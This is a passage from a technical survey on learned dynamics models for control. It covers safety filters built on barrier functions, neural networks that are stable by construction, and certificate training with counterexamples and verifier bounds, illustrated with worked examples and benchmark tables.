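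Learning the corrections takes fewer outputs and fits only the quantities the filter uses, which suits a fixed, hand-designed h. But a and b are specific to one barrier function. If h is a neural network still being trained, its gradient changes at every training step, and so do the corrections. A model of the whole dynamics works with any h, and engineers can also simulate it or pass it to a verifier.

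Taylor and colleagues assume that any control barrier function for the approximate model is also one for the true system. They justify this by supposing that the true system has the same actuation capability, and they set no input limits in their theory. With input limits, the running example violates the assumption, because even with exact corrections the program at x = 0.9 requires u ≤ −1.105, which the motor can't deliver.

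### Barriers whose first derivative does not contain the input

The same assumption requires u to appear in the first derivative of h. It doesn't for the cart with brakes if h is the distance d to the wall, because dh/dt is then −v. Ames and colleagues differentiate until the input appears. For the cart, the second derivative of d is the deceleration u. They define ν = dh/dt + p₁h and require dν/dt ≥ −p₂ν, with p₁ and p₂ positive. This keeps ν ≥ 0, which is the ordinary barrier condition on h, and for the cart it becomes

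u ≥ (p₁ + p₂)v − p₁p₂d.

The inequality is still linear in u. It works only if ν ≥ 0 at the start, and it doesn't account for the limits of the brakes. With p₁ = p₂ = 1 s⁻¹, a cart 10 m from the wall and moving toward it at 10 m/s has to decelerate at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can achieve.

In a learned model, the gain in the equation for d is rarely exactly zero. If it is 0.01, the program finds a solution at u = 100(v − αd), but in reality no braking force can change dd/dt at that instant. The engineer can prevent this by writing the known equation, dd/dt = −v, into the model and learning only the rest. A harder problem is that the second derivative of h depends on the slope of the learned drift, and a bound on the error in a function does not bound the error in its slope. For example, 0.001 sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1.

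### Models that are not control-affine

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, let u enter the network like any other variable and solve the resulting problem exactly. Their model works in discrete time and consists of ReLU units, each of which returns z = max(s, 0) for an incoming value s. If s lies between known bounds L < 0 and M > 0, the inequalities

z ≥ s, z ≥ 0, z ≤ s − L(1 − k), z ≤ Mk, with k equal to 0 or 1,

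describe the unit exactly, because k = 1 forces z = s and k = 0 forces z = 0. The filter's problem is then a mixed-integer program. In the worst case the work doubles with each added unit, although solvers usually rule out most combinations early. A step took 0.36 seconds for 100 units and 0.8 seconds for 200. *System-level Safety Guard* (2023) uses a similar program and also allows for a box of possible model errors.

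Solving one step exactly does not guarantee that the next step has a solution. Wei and Liu tune the barrier function's parameters by evolutionary search until every sampled state near the boundary has a safe input. They extend this result to the states between samples with a Lipschitz margin, as in the covering bound, but don't need the true system's Lipschitz constant. Their margin omits the difference in h between a state and its nearest sample, a term the next paper adds.

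*Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (Hu, Lan and Liu, 2024) avoids the integer variables by replacing each ReLU with an upper and a lower bound. For a simulated vehicle avoiding an obstacle, this cut the time per step from 0.34 to 0.022 seconds with three layers of 100 units, and from 226 to 0.21 seconds with four. The bounds leave a range of possible next states, and the constraint must hold for the worst of them. With a barrier function designed for the exact network, the vehicle hit the obstacle. A more cautious barrier function, which took 19.4 hours to compute instead of 4.57, prevented the collision. The theory is sound, but the implementation estimates the worst case by sampling, which can miss it. Hu, Lan and Liu also acknowledge that they do not consider mismatch between the network and the real system.

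### Making the input a state

Another method restores linearity for any model. The filter chooses the input's rate of change instead of the input itself:

du/dt = r(x, u) + v,

where r moves u towards the choice of a nominal controller and v is the new input. The extended state is (x, u), and its equation of motion is

d(x, u)/dt = (φ(x, u), r(x, u)) + (0, v).

This is affine in v however φ depends on u, because v appears only in the second part and with a gain of one. But the first derivative of h(x) no longer contains the filter's input, as with the braking cart, so the method goes one derivative further. It defines

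h_e(x, u) = ∇h(x)·φ(x, u) + αh(x).

The inequality h_e ≥ 0 is the original barrier condition. The filter enforces dh_e/dt ≥ −γh_e for some γ > 0, and the coefficient of v in this inequality is ∇h·∂φ/∂u.

The safe inputs can still form two separate groups, and the filter can't jump from one to the other because it changes the input gradually. For dx/dt = x − 2u², the coefficient of v is 8xu, which is zero at u = 0, so v has no immediate effect on h_e there.

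In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) build such a filter with a learned model, a learned nominal controller and a learned h. Their main test is a simulated racing car with six state variables and tyres that can lose grip. To separate the effects of state and input, they start the car in random states and apply random inputs, holding each for a short time. They also check ∂φ/∂u directly, because the filter depends on it, and find a median relative error of 8.4 per cent.

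A network learns the barrier function h from states labelled by simulating emergency manoeuvres. Each sampled state is labelled safe if at least one of 22 manoeuvres, run through the learned model for 1.5 seconds, avoids a collision. Ames and colleagues describe a similar construction with a single manoeuvre and known dynamics. Among states that are clear of the obstacle, the test labels 0.34 per cent unsafe at speeds below 1 metre per second and 4.37 per cent at speeds above 4 metres per second. Errors in the learned model therefore affect the filter through both the labels and the constraint.

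The program treats the actuator limits as hard bounds on v but lets the barrier constraints give way at a penalty. It therefore always has a solution, though not always a safe one. These are the results at 4 metres per second on 200 obstacle layouts that played no part in the tuning:

| Controller | Finished | Crashed or left the track | Stalled or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 |
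| Planner with a hand-derived filter | 55 | 70 | 75 |
| Planner with the learned filter | 169 | 0 | 31 |
| Learned nominal controller with the learned filter | 155 | 1 | 44 |

The hand-derived filter, whose vehicle model omits tyre slip and motor lag, made the car far less safe than it was with no filter. The learned filter averaged under 8 milliseconds per step on one processor core. No failures in 200 runs is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 1.5 per cent.

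On a simpler benchmark, Vamsi and colleagues compared their filter with SABLAS, an earlier method that trains the controller and certificate jointly and only penalizes violations of the input limits. Their filter respected the limits in every episode, while SABLAS did so in 53 per cent. But SABLAS reached the goal in 89 per cent of episodes, compared with 71 per cent for their filter.

They also lowered the racing track's friction from 1.0 to 0.7 without retraining. The planner alone was unsafe in seven of 16 layouts, and the filtered car was unsafe in one. The barrier constraints were violated in 1.0 per cent of steps, up from 0.16 per cent at the original friction.

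The method fails at 6 metres per second. The front tyre reaches its limit, and the coefficient of the steering input in the wall constraint passes through zero and changes sign, so the program steers the car into the wall. For a program with a single constraint, Vamsi and colleagues bound the error that the learned parts cause in the input. The bound grows as 1/σ⁴, where σ is the smallest magnitude of the input's coefficient in the constraint. They conclude that a filter for these speeds has to plan several steps ahead.

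## Dynamics models that are stable or safe by construction

The control-affine form restricts how the input enters a model. Other designs restrict the motion itself, so that the model is stable, or its trajectories stay in a safe set, whatever its weights. The learned model then doesn't need to be verified for that property. But if the true system lacks the property, the restriction makes the model wrong.

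### Projection onto stable dynamics

Manek and Kolter (2019), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, start with two networks: an ordinary network φ₀(x), which is the raw model of a system without inputs, and a candidate Lyapunov function V. Their learned model is

φ(x) = φ₀(x) − ∇V(x) · max(0, ∇V(x)·φ₀(x) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖².

The second expression inside the maximum is the amount by which the raw model violates the condition dV/dt ≤ −αV. Here α is a decay rate, like κ in the first section. Where the raw model satisfies the condition, φ equals φ₀. Elsewhere the formula subtracts just enough of ∇V to make dV/dt exactly −αV. Taking the dot product of both sides with ∇V confirms this. A safety filter without input limits uses the same calculation, but corrects the input instead of the velocity. Both networks train together on recorded derivatives.

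V must be zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and its gradient must vanish only at the target. Manek and Kolter build it from an input-convex network g, whose output is a convex function of x. Each layer adds a linear function of x to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then applies a convex function that never decreases. The weights on the previous layer must be non-negative, because a sum of convex functions is convex but a difference may not be. Then

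V(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖²,

where σ is a smoothed ReLU and ε is a small positive number. The first term is zero at the target and never negative, so V(x) is at least ε‖x‖². If V is also at most M‖x‖², the decay of V gives

‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(M/ε) ‖x(0)‖ e^(−αt/2)

from every starting state, even if the networks have random weights.

If V had a second minimum at a state p, its gradient would be zero there. Then dV/dt would be zero at p for any model, but the condition requires a negative value, −αV(p). Close to p, the formula would divide by an ever smaller gradient, so the model's speed would grow without limit. Nearby trajectories would also end up at p instead of at the target, because V decreases towards p.

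Convexity rules out such minima but also limits the shapes V can take. Manek and Kolter offer a version that first passes x through an invertible map, but its proof has a gap, because away from the target the gradient of ε‖x‖² can cancel the gradient of the warped term. Cheng, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *Learning Stable and Passive Neural Differential Equations*, instead use V = ½‖g(x) − g(0)‖², where g is a bi-Lipschitz network, which changes the distance between any two states by a factor between μ and ν, both positive and chosen in advance. This V has zero gradient only at the target, and its level sets need not be convex. In tests on a damped double pendulum, a projection model with a convex V whose minimum was not fixed at the target settled in the wrong place from some starting states. Another projection model, whose V was an ordinary network, oscillated.

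In the original experiments, Manek and Kolter simulated damped pendulums. For a pendulum with eight links, an ordinary network's prediction error kept growing over the simulation, while the stable model's error rose and then fell because the pendulum and the model's predicted motion both came to rest. They also generated video by compressing each frame to 320 numbers, predicting how the numbers change and converting them back into images. The model went on producing realistic frames with the projection, but without it the predictions soon diverged and the picture froze.

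### A perfect model made wrong

Consider the unstable system dx/dt = x, with V = x²/2 and α = 1, and suppose that training has produced a perfect raw model, φ₀(x) = x. Then ∇V·φ₀ + αV = x² + x²/2 = 1.5x². Dividing by ‖∇V‖² = x² leaves 1.5, so the formula subtracts 1.5x:

dx/dt = x − 1.5x = −0.5x.

V certifies that this model is stable, but the model's predicted derivative is off by 1.5|x|. Starting from x = 1, the model predicts a state of 0.37 after two units of time, while the true state is 7.4.

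Changing V or α, adding data or enlarging the network would not help. A stable model in one dimension must move towards zero from every nonzero state, but the true system moves away from zero at speed |x|, so the model's error always exceeds |x|.

The construction therefore proves a property only of the model. A verifier would not catch the mistake, because it checks V against the same model. The mistake does show up in recorded motion, where the measured derivative at x = 1 is 1 and the model's is −0.5. An engineer can also train the raw model alone before applying the projection. If the raw model fits the data well and the projection changes it a lot, the data contradict the constraint.

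Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, use this correction as a training signal. They assume known dynamics and learn a controller and V. During training, they project the real closed loop onto stable dynamics and adjust the networks to shrink the distance e(x) between the two. The projection makes V fall at a rate of at least ‖∇V‖ω(x), where ω is a learned positive function. If e(x) < ω(x) everywhere outside a small ball in which the controller is already known to work, the real closed loop is globally stable. In the example above, ω is 0.5|x| and e is 1.5|x|, so the condition correctly fails.

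e is the amount by which the real dynamics miss the required rate, divided by ‖∇V‖, so e < ω holds exactly where V decreases along the real dynamics. This is the ordinary Lyapunov inequality, and Pauli and Barreau acknowledge that someone still has to verify it after training.

### Target, rate and region

Projection can also distort the model of a stable system. Under the controller u = −2x, the true system in the running example follows dx/dt = 0.2 − 0.8x while |x| ≤ 0.5, and it settles at 0.25. If the engineer sets the target at zero, with V and α as before, the projection changes even a perfect raw model to dx/dt = −0.5x for positive x, and the projected model settles at zero. Its dx/dt also jumps from 0.2 to 0 at the target, so the model has no Lipschitz constant and the covering bound does not apply.

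The decay rate is also an assumption. If the true system is dx/dt = −0.1x, the same projection produces the model dx/dt = −0.5x, which settles five times as fast.

The projection also makes the model converge from every state, but many systems converge only from states near the equilibrium. For example, dx/dt = −x + x³ converges to zero from |x| < 1 and diverges from |x| > 1. With V = x²/2 and α = 1, the projection changes the model wherever |x| exceeds 0.71, even though the true system converges from states with 0.71 < |x| < 1. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens in general. Trajectories on the boundary of the region of attraction stay on it, so a V that fits the true system should be constant along them. The projection forces V to fall there, which adds an error of about αV/‖∇V‖.

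Their own model sets the component of the velocity along the gradient so that

dV/dt = −‖∇V‖ ω(x)(1 − V²), with ω positive away from the target.

The right-hand side is negative while V < 1 and zero at V = 1, so the set where V < 1 is exactly the model's region of attraction. With V = x² and ω = |x|/(1 + x²), the formula reproduces −x + x³ without error.

"Exactly" applies to the learned model, not to the true system. In a simulated two-machine power system, 3.3 per cent of the test states that the model placed in the region of attraction did not converge under the true dynamics. A sum-of-squares method produced no such errors, but it found a much smaller region and needed the true equations.

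### Models with inputs

If the model has an input, requiring V to fall for every input would exclude most machines. Min, Richards and Azizan (2023), in *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability*, therefore learn a controller π as well and require V to fall only when the controller is in charge:

φ(x, u) = φ₀(x, u) − ∇V(x) · max(0, ∇V(x)·φ₀(x, π(x)) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖².

The correction depends on the state but not on u, so it changes the drift without changing the effect of the input. *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models* (2022) has a related design for control-affine systems with a known gain.

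This can hide the limits of a motor. In the running example, suppose the raw model is the learned model x + u, and the state is x = 2. Even at full input, u = −1, the state moves outward at speed 1. With V = x²/2 and α = 1, the projection subtracts 2 from the drift, so the projected model moves inward at speed 1 under the same input. The true system moves outward at speed 1.3, and no admissible input can bring it back.

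Min and colleagues trained on 100,000 samples each from a Van der Pol oscillator, an inverted pendulum and a bicycle following a circular path. In simulation, the learned controllers stabilized all three true systems. They also prove that the true system reaches a ball of radius r around the target if it stays in the sampled region and the covering bound is smaller than αεr²/M, where M is the largest gradient of V outside that ball.

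They don't evaluate this condition for their experiments, but a rough calculation suggests it is hard to satisfy. For the oscillator, K_f is about 4.5, and a typical point is about 0.05 from the nearest sample. The calculation assumes that the model fits every sample exactly and is no steeper than the true system, that α is 5, the larger of the two values they used, and that M comes only from the quadratic term in V. The theorem then guarantees only that the state reaches a ball of radius about 0.6, in a region that extends 1.3 in each direction. The simulated controllers did much better than this guarantee.

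### Cycles, energy and contraction

For systems that never come to rest, Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets*, replace the target state with a target set, such as a closed orbit. The orbit's shape is usually unknown, so they learn an invertible map to coordinates in which it is a circle. In these coordinates, a projection pulls trajectories towards the circle, and a second correction keeps them on it.

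They tested the method on the vortices behind a cylinder in a flow, using data from before the regular oscillation had fully developed. Neither a model with a stable rest state nor an unconstrained model reproduced the oscillation. The model with a built-in cycle produced a plausible oscillation, slightly out of phase. They knew from fluid dynamics, rather than from the training data, that there was a cycle to find.

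Cheng and colleagues avoid projection altogether. They write the dynamics as

dx/dt = [J(x) − R(x)]∇V(x),

where V acts as an energy, J is skew-symmetric (its transpose is −J) and R is positive definite. The J term moves the state along level sets of V without changing its value, and the R term makes V fall at the rate ∇V·R∇V. Networks can supply J and R freely as long as they keep these symmetries. On the double pendulum, this model fitted the data better than both projection models, and its simulation error shrank to zero as the pendulum came to rest. Adding an input term B(x)u, with output Bᵀ∇V, makes the model passive, meaning that its stored energy never rises faster than the input supplies it.

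Contraction is a stronger form of stability that doesn't require specifying a rest state. In a contracting system, any two trajectories under the same input approach each other exponentially. The closed loop 0.2 − 0.8x contracts because the gap between two solutions shrinks as e^(−0.8t), so a contracting model can fit it without being given its rest state, 0.25. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) describes a family of networks that contract for every value of their parameters, so ordinary training methods apply. The family includes all stable linear systems. A follow-up, *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025), reduces the number of state variables while keeping the guarantee. No contracting model can represent a system with two rest states, because trajectories that start at them never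 approach each other.

### Models that stay in a safe set

*Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (Liu, Wang and Manchester, 2026) obtains safety by deforming a simple system. A bi-Lipschitz network g maps the safe set onto a ball, where the state z = g(x) moves in a straight line to the goal z*, following dz/dt = λ(z* − z). A straight line between two points of a ball stays in the ball, so the path in the original coordinates stays in the safe set, for any start and goal in that set. The explicit barrier function h(x) = 1 − ‖g(x)‖² satisfies dh/dt ≥ −2λh in the safe set. The method can't handle a safe set with a hole in it, such as the floor around a pillar, because no such map turns it into a ball. The map is also learned from samples labelled safe or unsafe, so errors in the learned boundary carry over to the guarantee.

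*Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2026) uses the energy form with inputs but lets the energy have several valleys, so the model can have several stable rest states with unstable ones between them. A safe set is the part of a valley below some energy level. It is invariant as long as the input can't add energy at the set's boundary faster than the model dissipates it. For dx/dt = −x + u with energy x²/2, the set |x| ≤ 1 is invariant for any input with |u| ≤ 1. If the model error can reach 0.2, the input limit drops to 0.8. Betteti and colleagues acknowledge that without such an allowance for model error, their certificates apply to the learned dynamics but not automatically to the physical system.

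*Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control* (Jimenez Rodriguez, 2026) includes a method that trains a neural differential equation to keep a chosen set invariant, then certifies the result by checking the set's boundary. For a simulated Segway, the certificate covers errors of up to 2 per cent in each physical parameter. Unlike a built-in constraint, which always holds, the training can fail, but the check reveals the failure.

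### When the constraint is a sound assumption

Requiring a learned model to have a property that the real system has should improve it, because the requirement rules out only wrong models. Published comparisons mostly fit this expectation. The errors below are comparable only within a row, and those from Harting and colleagues are medians.

| System | Source | Constrained model | Comparison model |
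|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator run backwards | Harting and colleagues | globally stable: 0.653 | locally stable: 0.078 |
| Two-machine power system | Harting and colleagues | globally stable: 0.002 | locally stable: 0.014 |
| Three-link pendulum | Betteti and colleagues | energy-based: 0.014 | published result: 0.051 |
| Small drone, 0.5 seconds ahead | Betteti and colleagues | energy-based: 12.5 | unconstrained: 13.7 |
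| Small drone, 5 seconds ahead | Betteti and colleagues | energy-based: 369 | unconstrained: 1,364 |
| Silverbox, an electronic oscillator | Betteti and colleagues | energy-based: 0.422 | published result: 0.293 |

The backwards oscillator converges only when it starts inside a bounded region, so assuming global stability is wrong and makes the model less accurate. The mean errors are much closer, at 0.571 and 0.524, because the locally stable model predicts a few trajectories badly. The power system isn't globally stable either, but a small change to its equations would make it globally stable, and the false assumption does little harm.

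Part of the energy-based model's long-range gain on the drone is automatic, because the model's predictions can't leave a bounded set and the drone also stays in one, which limits the error. On a flight pattern absent from the training data, the model was less accurate than the unconstrained network over half a second, but over five seconds its error stayed bounded while the network's grew rapidly.

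Physics can justify the stability constraint. A pendulum with friction and no motor loses energy until it hangs still, and a circuit of resistors, capacitors and coils can't release more energy than it has received. The engineer still has to get the rest state and the decay rate right. Even then, the learned V may not decrease along the true system's trajectories, although some other Lyapunov function does.

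The constraint is also sound when the model is used to plan motion rather than to describe existing dynamics. Liu and colleagues assume a robot whose controller sets its velocity directly, dx/dt = u. The robot uses the model's velocity as its command, so the model is accurate to the extent that the motors produce that velocity. The remaining error is tracking error, which the engineer can measure while the robot moves.

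Neither justification holds for a machine under an untested controller. The engineer wants to find out whether the closed loop is stable, and a model that is stable by construction assumes that it is.

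## Training a neural certificate with counterexamples

If the learned model has no built-in stability, the engineer has to look for a certificate separately. The usual method extends the training described in the first section by searching the region for states that violate the certificate's inequalities, then training again with those states added. Most papers assume exact equations of motion, but here the learned model is used instead.

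### The loop

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a Lyapunov function V and a controller π together in this way:

1. Draw N random states x₁, …, x_N from the region.
2. Compute a loss that measures how badly V violates its conditions at those states.
3. Adjust V and π by gradient descent to reduce the loss, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until it settles.
4. Search the whole region for a state where V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0.
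5. Add any such states to the samples and return to step 2. Stop when a solver proves that there are none.

With the learned model φ in place of the true equations, their loss is

(1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, ∇V(xᵢ)·φ(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)))] + V(0)².

Each maximum is zero where its condition holds and otherwise grows with the violation. Counterexamples need no labels because the formula gives the loss at any state.

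The loop is older than neural certificates. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, used it to find polynomial control Lyapunov functions and proved that it converges. A demonstrator supplies an input at each counterexample, which makes the decrease condition linear in the polynomial's coefficients, so each counterexample rules out a half-space of them. The condition isn't linear in a neural network's weights, and retraining on one counterexample can create another, so the neural version has no such proof.

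In a simple example, the learned model is dx/dt = x + u on the region |x| ≤ 0.9, V is fixed at x², and the controller is u = −kx, cut off at ±1. While the input is below its limit, dV/dt = 2(1 − k)x². If training starts at k = 0.8, every sampled state other than zero violates the condition, and gradient descent raises k. The loss reaches zero as soon as k passes 1, and the search then finds no violations. If training stops at k = 1.001, the certificate is valid for the learned model, but the true system under this controller follows dx/dt = 0.2 + 0.099x. It drifts away from the target and does not return, even when the input reaches its limit.

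### A loss for a barrier function

For a control barrier function, the loss has to keep h negative at forbidden states and make the barrier condition hold at the others. It should also favour a large safe set. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, combine these aims. Let r(x) be the distance from an allowed state x to the nearest forbidden one, and let

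q(x) = max over u in U of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + αh(x),

so that the barrier condition is q ≥ 0. The loss is the average of |min(r(x) − h(x), q(x) − λ)| over the allowed samples, plus the average of max(0, h(x) + λ) over the forbidden ones, with λ = 0.05 as a small margin.

The first average is zero only if, at every allowed sample, both r − h and q − λ are non-negative and at least one of them is zero. Minimising it pushes h as high as these conditions allow, which enlarges the set where h ≥ 0. A loss that only penalised negative q would be zero for any valid h, however small its safe set.

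The gradient of h determines which corner of U gives the best input, and this gradient is mostly wrong early in training. Training can then reach a deadlock in which fixing some states causes violations at others. Wang and colleagues avoid this by training a second network to choose the corner.

### Conditions built into the networks

The V(0)² term makes V nearly zero at the target, but the minimum of V may still be slightly away from the target. Suppose k = 2, so the learned model follows dx/dt = −x near the target, and training produces V = (x − 0.01)². V then rises as x falls from 0.01 to 0. The V(0)² term is only 10⁻⁸, and 500 random samples from −1 to 1 all miss the interval between 0 and 0.01 8 per cent of the time.

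Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, remove the problem by construction. With N an ordinary network, R an adjustable matrix and ε a small positive number, they use

V(x) = |N(x) − N(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Both terms are zero at the target, and the second is positive everywhere else because the matrix is invertible. This V has kinks, which is acceptable because their systems run in discrete time. They use it only for systems with two physical state variables and full state measurement. For larger ones V is the quadratic xᵀ(εI + RᵀR)x, so their quadrotor certificates are not neural networks, although the controllers are.

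In continuous time, the gradient of V must also be zero only at the target, as in the projection method. *PolarNet* (2026) introduces a network that has this property by construction and presents it as the first such network for Lyapunov learning, but Cheng and colleagues' bi-Lipschitz V already had the property in 2024.

The controller also has to hold the system at the target. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, write it as

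u(x) = c tanh(N(x) − N(0) + artanh(u*/c)),

where c is the input limit and u* the input that holds the target. At x = 0 this gives exactly u*, and tanh keeps |u| below c everywhere. They criticise Chang and colleagues for mishandling this condition, so that the target need not be a rest state and the convergence guarantee is unsound. The formula is only as good as u*, which comes from the model. In the running example the learned model gives u* = 0, but holding the true system at zero takes −0.22.

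Because tanh never reaches its limit, a tanh controller stabilizes a slightly smaller region than full input could. With u = −tanh(2x), the learned model converges from |x| < 0.96, whereas full input can bring it back from any |x| < 1.

Chang and colleagues initialise the controller as a linear-quadratic regulator, the linear controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and inputs for the dynamics linearised at the target. This regulator already works near the target, and gradient descent from a random controller seldom finds a good one. V can start from random weights.

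### Searching for violations

A full solver check is slow, so many methods use a faster search during training. Projected gradient descent starts from random states, moves each one a short step in the direction that increases the violation, puts any that leave the region back inside, and repeats. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), a method for systems with varying parameters, uses this search instead of solvers and keeps the states it finds in a buffer for retraining. A particle swarm moves each candidate state towards the worst violations that it and the other candidates have found. This needs no gradients, so it suits simulators that can't supply derivatives, but it usually takes many more evaluations.

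If either search finds no violations, that does not prove the conditions hold. After Li and colleagues had trained a controller for a drone with 12 state variables against counterexamples for a long time, longer searches with more restarts often still found violations. Chang and colleagues' solver can wrongly return a state that only nearly violates a condition, but this is harmless because the loss at such a state is zero.

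### How training fails

If no certificate exists for the chosen region, the training loop never ends. No admissible input can move the learned model inward from x = 1 or beyond, so a box that reaches 1.2 always contains violations. Counterexamples also keep appearing when the network is too small or the optimizer is stuck. Simulating the closed loop from a recurring counterexample can help distinguish these cases, because a diverging trajectory shows that no V can certify that state with the current controller.

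A poor starting point can also prevent the loop from ending. Li and colleagues trained on counterexamples alone for a cart-pole and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Every run failed because counterexamples accumulated faster than training could remove them.

Training can also succeed by making the certified set tiny. If the decrease condition applies only where V < 1, V = 10⁶x² satisfies it but certifies only |x| < 0.001. Likewise, if the barrier condition applies only where h ≥ 0, h = −1 is a valid barrier function with an empty safe set. Shi and colleagues therefore draw random states and, if too few have V < 1, add a penalty on the others. Chang and colleagues add the average of ‖x‖ − aV(x), with a tunable a, to control how fast V grows with distance. As printed, minimizing this term only pushes V up, because ‖x‖ doesn't depend on the weights. Squaring the difference would make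 V roughly proportional to distance, so its level sets would be nearly round and fill more of a ball-shaped region than thin ellipses would.

A neural certificate can violate its conditions even when its training loss is low. Wang and colleagues used an earlier method to train a barrier function for a pendulum on a million states until the loss converged. The function still violated the barrier condition at 13 points on a million-point test grid.

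### Putting the verifier in the loop

Wang and colleagues run their verifier after every 20 passes through the data. It divides the state space into boxes, computes guaranteed bounds on the conditions in each, and splits the boxes that fail. The centres of boxes that still fail at the minimum size become new training states.

On the pendulum, with 36 hidden units and the box method as the checker, training and verification took 1,214 seconds in total. With the same loss and a satisfiability solver as the checker, the loop reached its limit of 100 iterations after 5,312 seconds without finding a certificate. Each check took about 15 seconds with either checker, but the solver returned only a few counterexamples at a time, so it took 1.34 seconds per counterexample, compared with 0.004 seconds for the box method.

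The method also needs bounds on the dynamics in each box. Wang and colleagues allow Taylor models or sampling for this, but sampling can miss the extremes, so the result is not a proof. If the learned model is a neural network, the verifier can bound it like any other network, without sampling.

### Training on the verifier's bounds

Counterexamples correct a network at individual points, but a verifier works with bounds over boxes, so two networks with zero loss can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Take the learned model with u = −kx and a box 0 < a ≤ x ≤ b, with the input below its limit. The crudest bounding method treats x and u as unrelated, so its upper bound on x + u is b − ka, and the box passes only if b < ka. Covering the states from 0.001 to 0.3 takes nine boxes with k = 2 but only six with k = 3. The ordinary loss is zero for both controllers, but a loss computed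 from the bounds is lower for k = 3.

Shi and colleagues train on such bounds. For a discrete-time system with next state x⁺, they require V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ inside the region wherever V(x) < 1, and g(x) measures the violation of these conditions. The verifier computes an upper bound ḡ on g over each box. Training minimises the average of max(0, ḡ + 10⁻⁴), which is possible because ḡ is a differentiable function of the network's weights. A second loss term, with a small coefficient, penalises the worst point that gradient search finds in each box.

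Bounds over the whole region would be too loose to be useful, so training starts from a coarse grid of boxes. After each round, training cuts every failing box in half along the dimension that most reduces the loss. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million, and 95.6 per cent of them passed by the end of training. The final verifier starts from these boxes and further splits those that failed.

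The comparison below is with the best earlier counterexample method. In the second system, the controller must estimate the state from range measurements, which brings the number of variables to eight.

| Quadrotor | Method | Training | Verification | Certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | Counterexamples | 8.1 minutes | 1.1 hours | 3.29 |
| Full state | Certified training | 1.5 hours | 49 seconds | 54.39 |
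| Estimated state | Counterexamples | 7.5 minutes | 8.9 hours | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Estimated state | Certified training | 2.0 hours | 0.8 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

With the full state, certified training takes slightly longer overall but certifies a larger set. With the estimated state, it saves more than six hours. When the verifier did not reuse the training boxes in this case, it had not finished after 12 hours. The certified volume grows by a factor of 164, which in eight dimensions makes the set 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The set still fills only about 0.1 per cent of the box that the verifier checked.

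### When a loss of zero is a proof

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, up to 6 per cent of the boxes still fail when training ends, and a separate verification run has to deal with them. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, continue training until nothing is left to check. Their systems have no free input, so any controller is already fixed. Their barrier function B has the opposite sign from h. It must be positive on the unsafe set and at most zero on the set of starting states, and dB/dt must be negative wherever B = 0. The loss adds up

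- max(0, ε − the lower bound of B on the unsafe set),
- max(0, the upper bound of B on the starting set), and
- max(0, ε + the upper bound of dB/dt) for each piece of a cover of the states where B = 0.

If the sum is zero, all three conditions hold at every relevant state, so the network is a valid certificate. The strict inequality also means the gradient of B can't vanish on the boundary, which excludes the x³ example from the first section.

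The third term takes a lot of computation because the set where B = 0 moves whenever the weights change, so the program has to split the state space again at each training step. It then discards the parts where B cannot be zero and bounds dB/dt on the rest. It represents the parts as zonotopes, which are boxes that may be skewed and have extra pairs of parallel faces.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested set-based training on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, starting from ten random networks for each, and all 130 runs succeeded. FOSSIL, a tool that implements the counterexample loop, succeeded in 70 to 90 per cent of runs on three of the systems and in all runs on the other ten. On a linear system with eight variables, FOSSIL took 47.7 seconds on average, compared with 1.0 for set-based training. FOSSIL was faster on four systems, in one case taking 0.1 seconds compared with 19,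 although they describe it as "consistently slower".

The perfect success rate also depends on choosing a suitable network for each system. On a linear system with four variables, a single linear layer always succeeded, while networks with two or three linear layers succeeded in 30 to 90 per cent of runs. On a system with exponential terms, the single layer never succeeded.

### Zubov's equation

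Most certificate losses accept any V that decreases. Li and colleagues instead train V towards one particular function, whose level sets reveal the whole region of attraction. For a closed loop with trajectory x(t) starting at x, it is

W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖² dt), with a > 0.

The integral is finite if the trajectory converges quickly enough, as it does for a well-controlled system, and infinite if the trajectory never settles. W is therefore below 1 inside the region of attraction and equal to 1 outside. Differentiating along the trajectory gives a form of Zubov's equation,

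∇W(x)·φ(x, π(x)) = −a(1 − W(x)²)‖x‖²,

and training penalises the difference between the two sides. For the learned model with u = −2x cut off at ±1 and a = 1, W is 0.12 at x = 0.5, 0.78 at 0.9 and 0.997 at 0.99, and it reaches 1 at x = 1.

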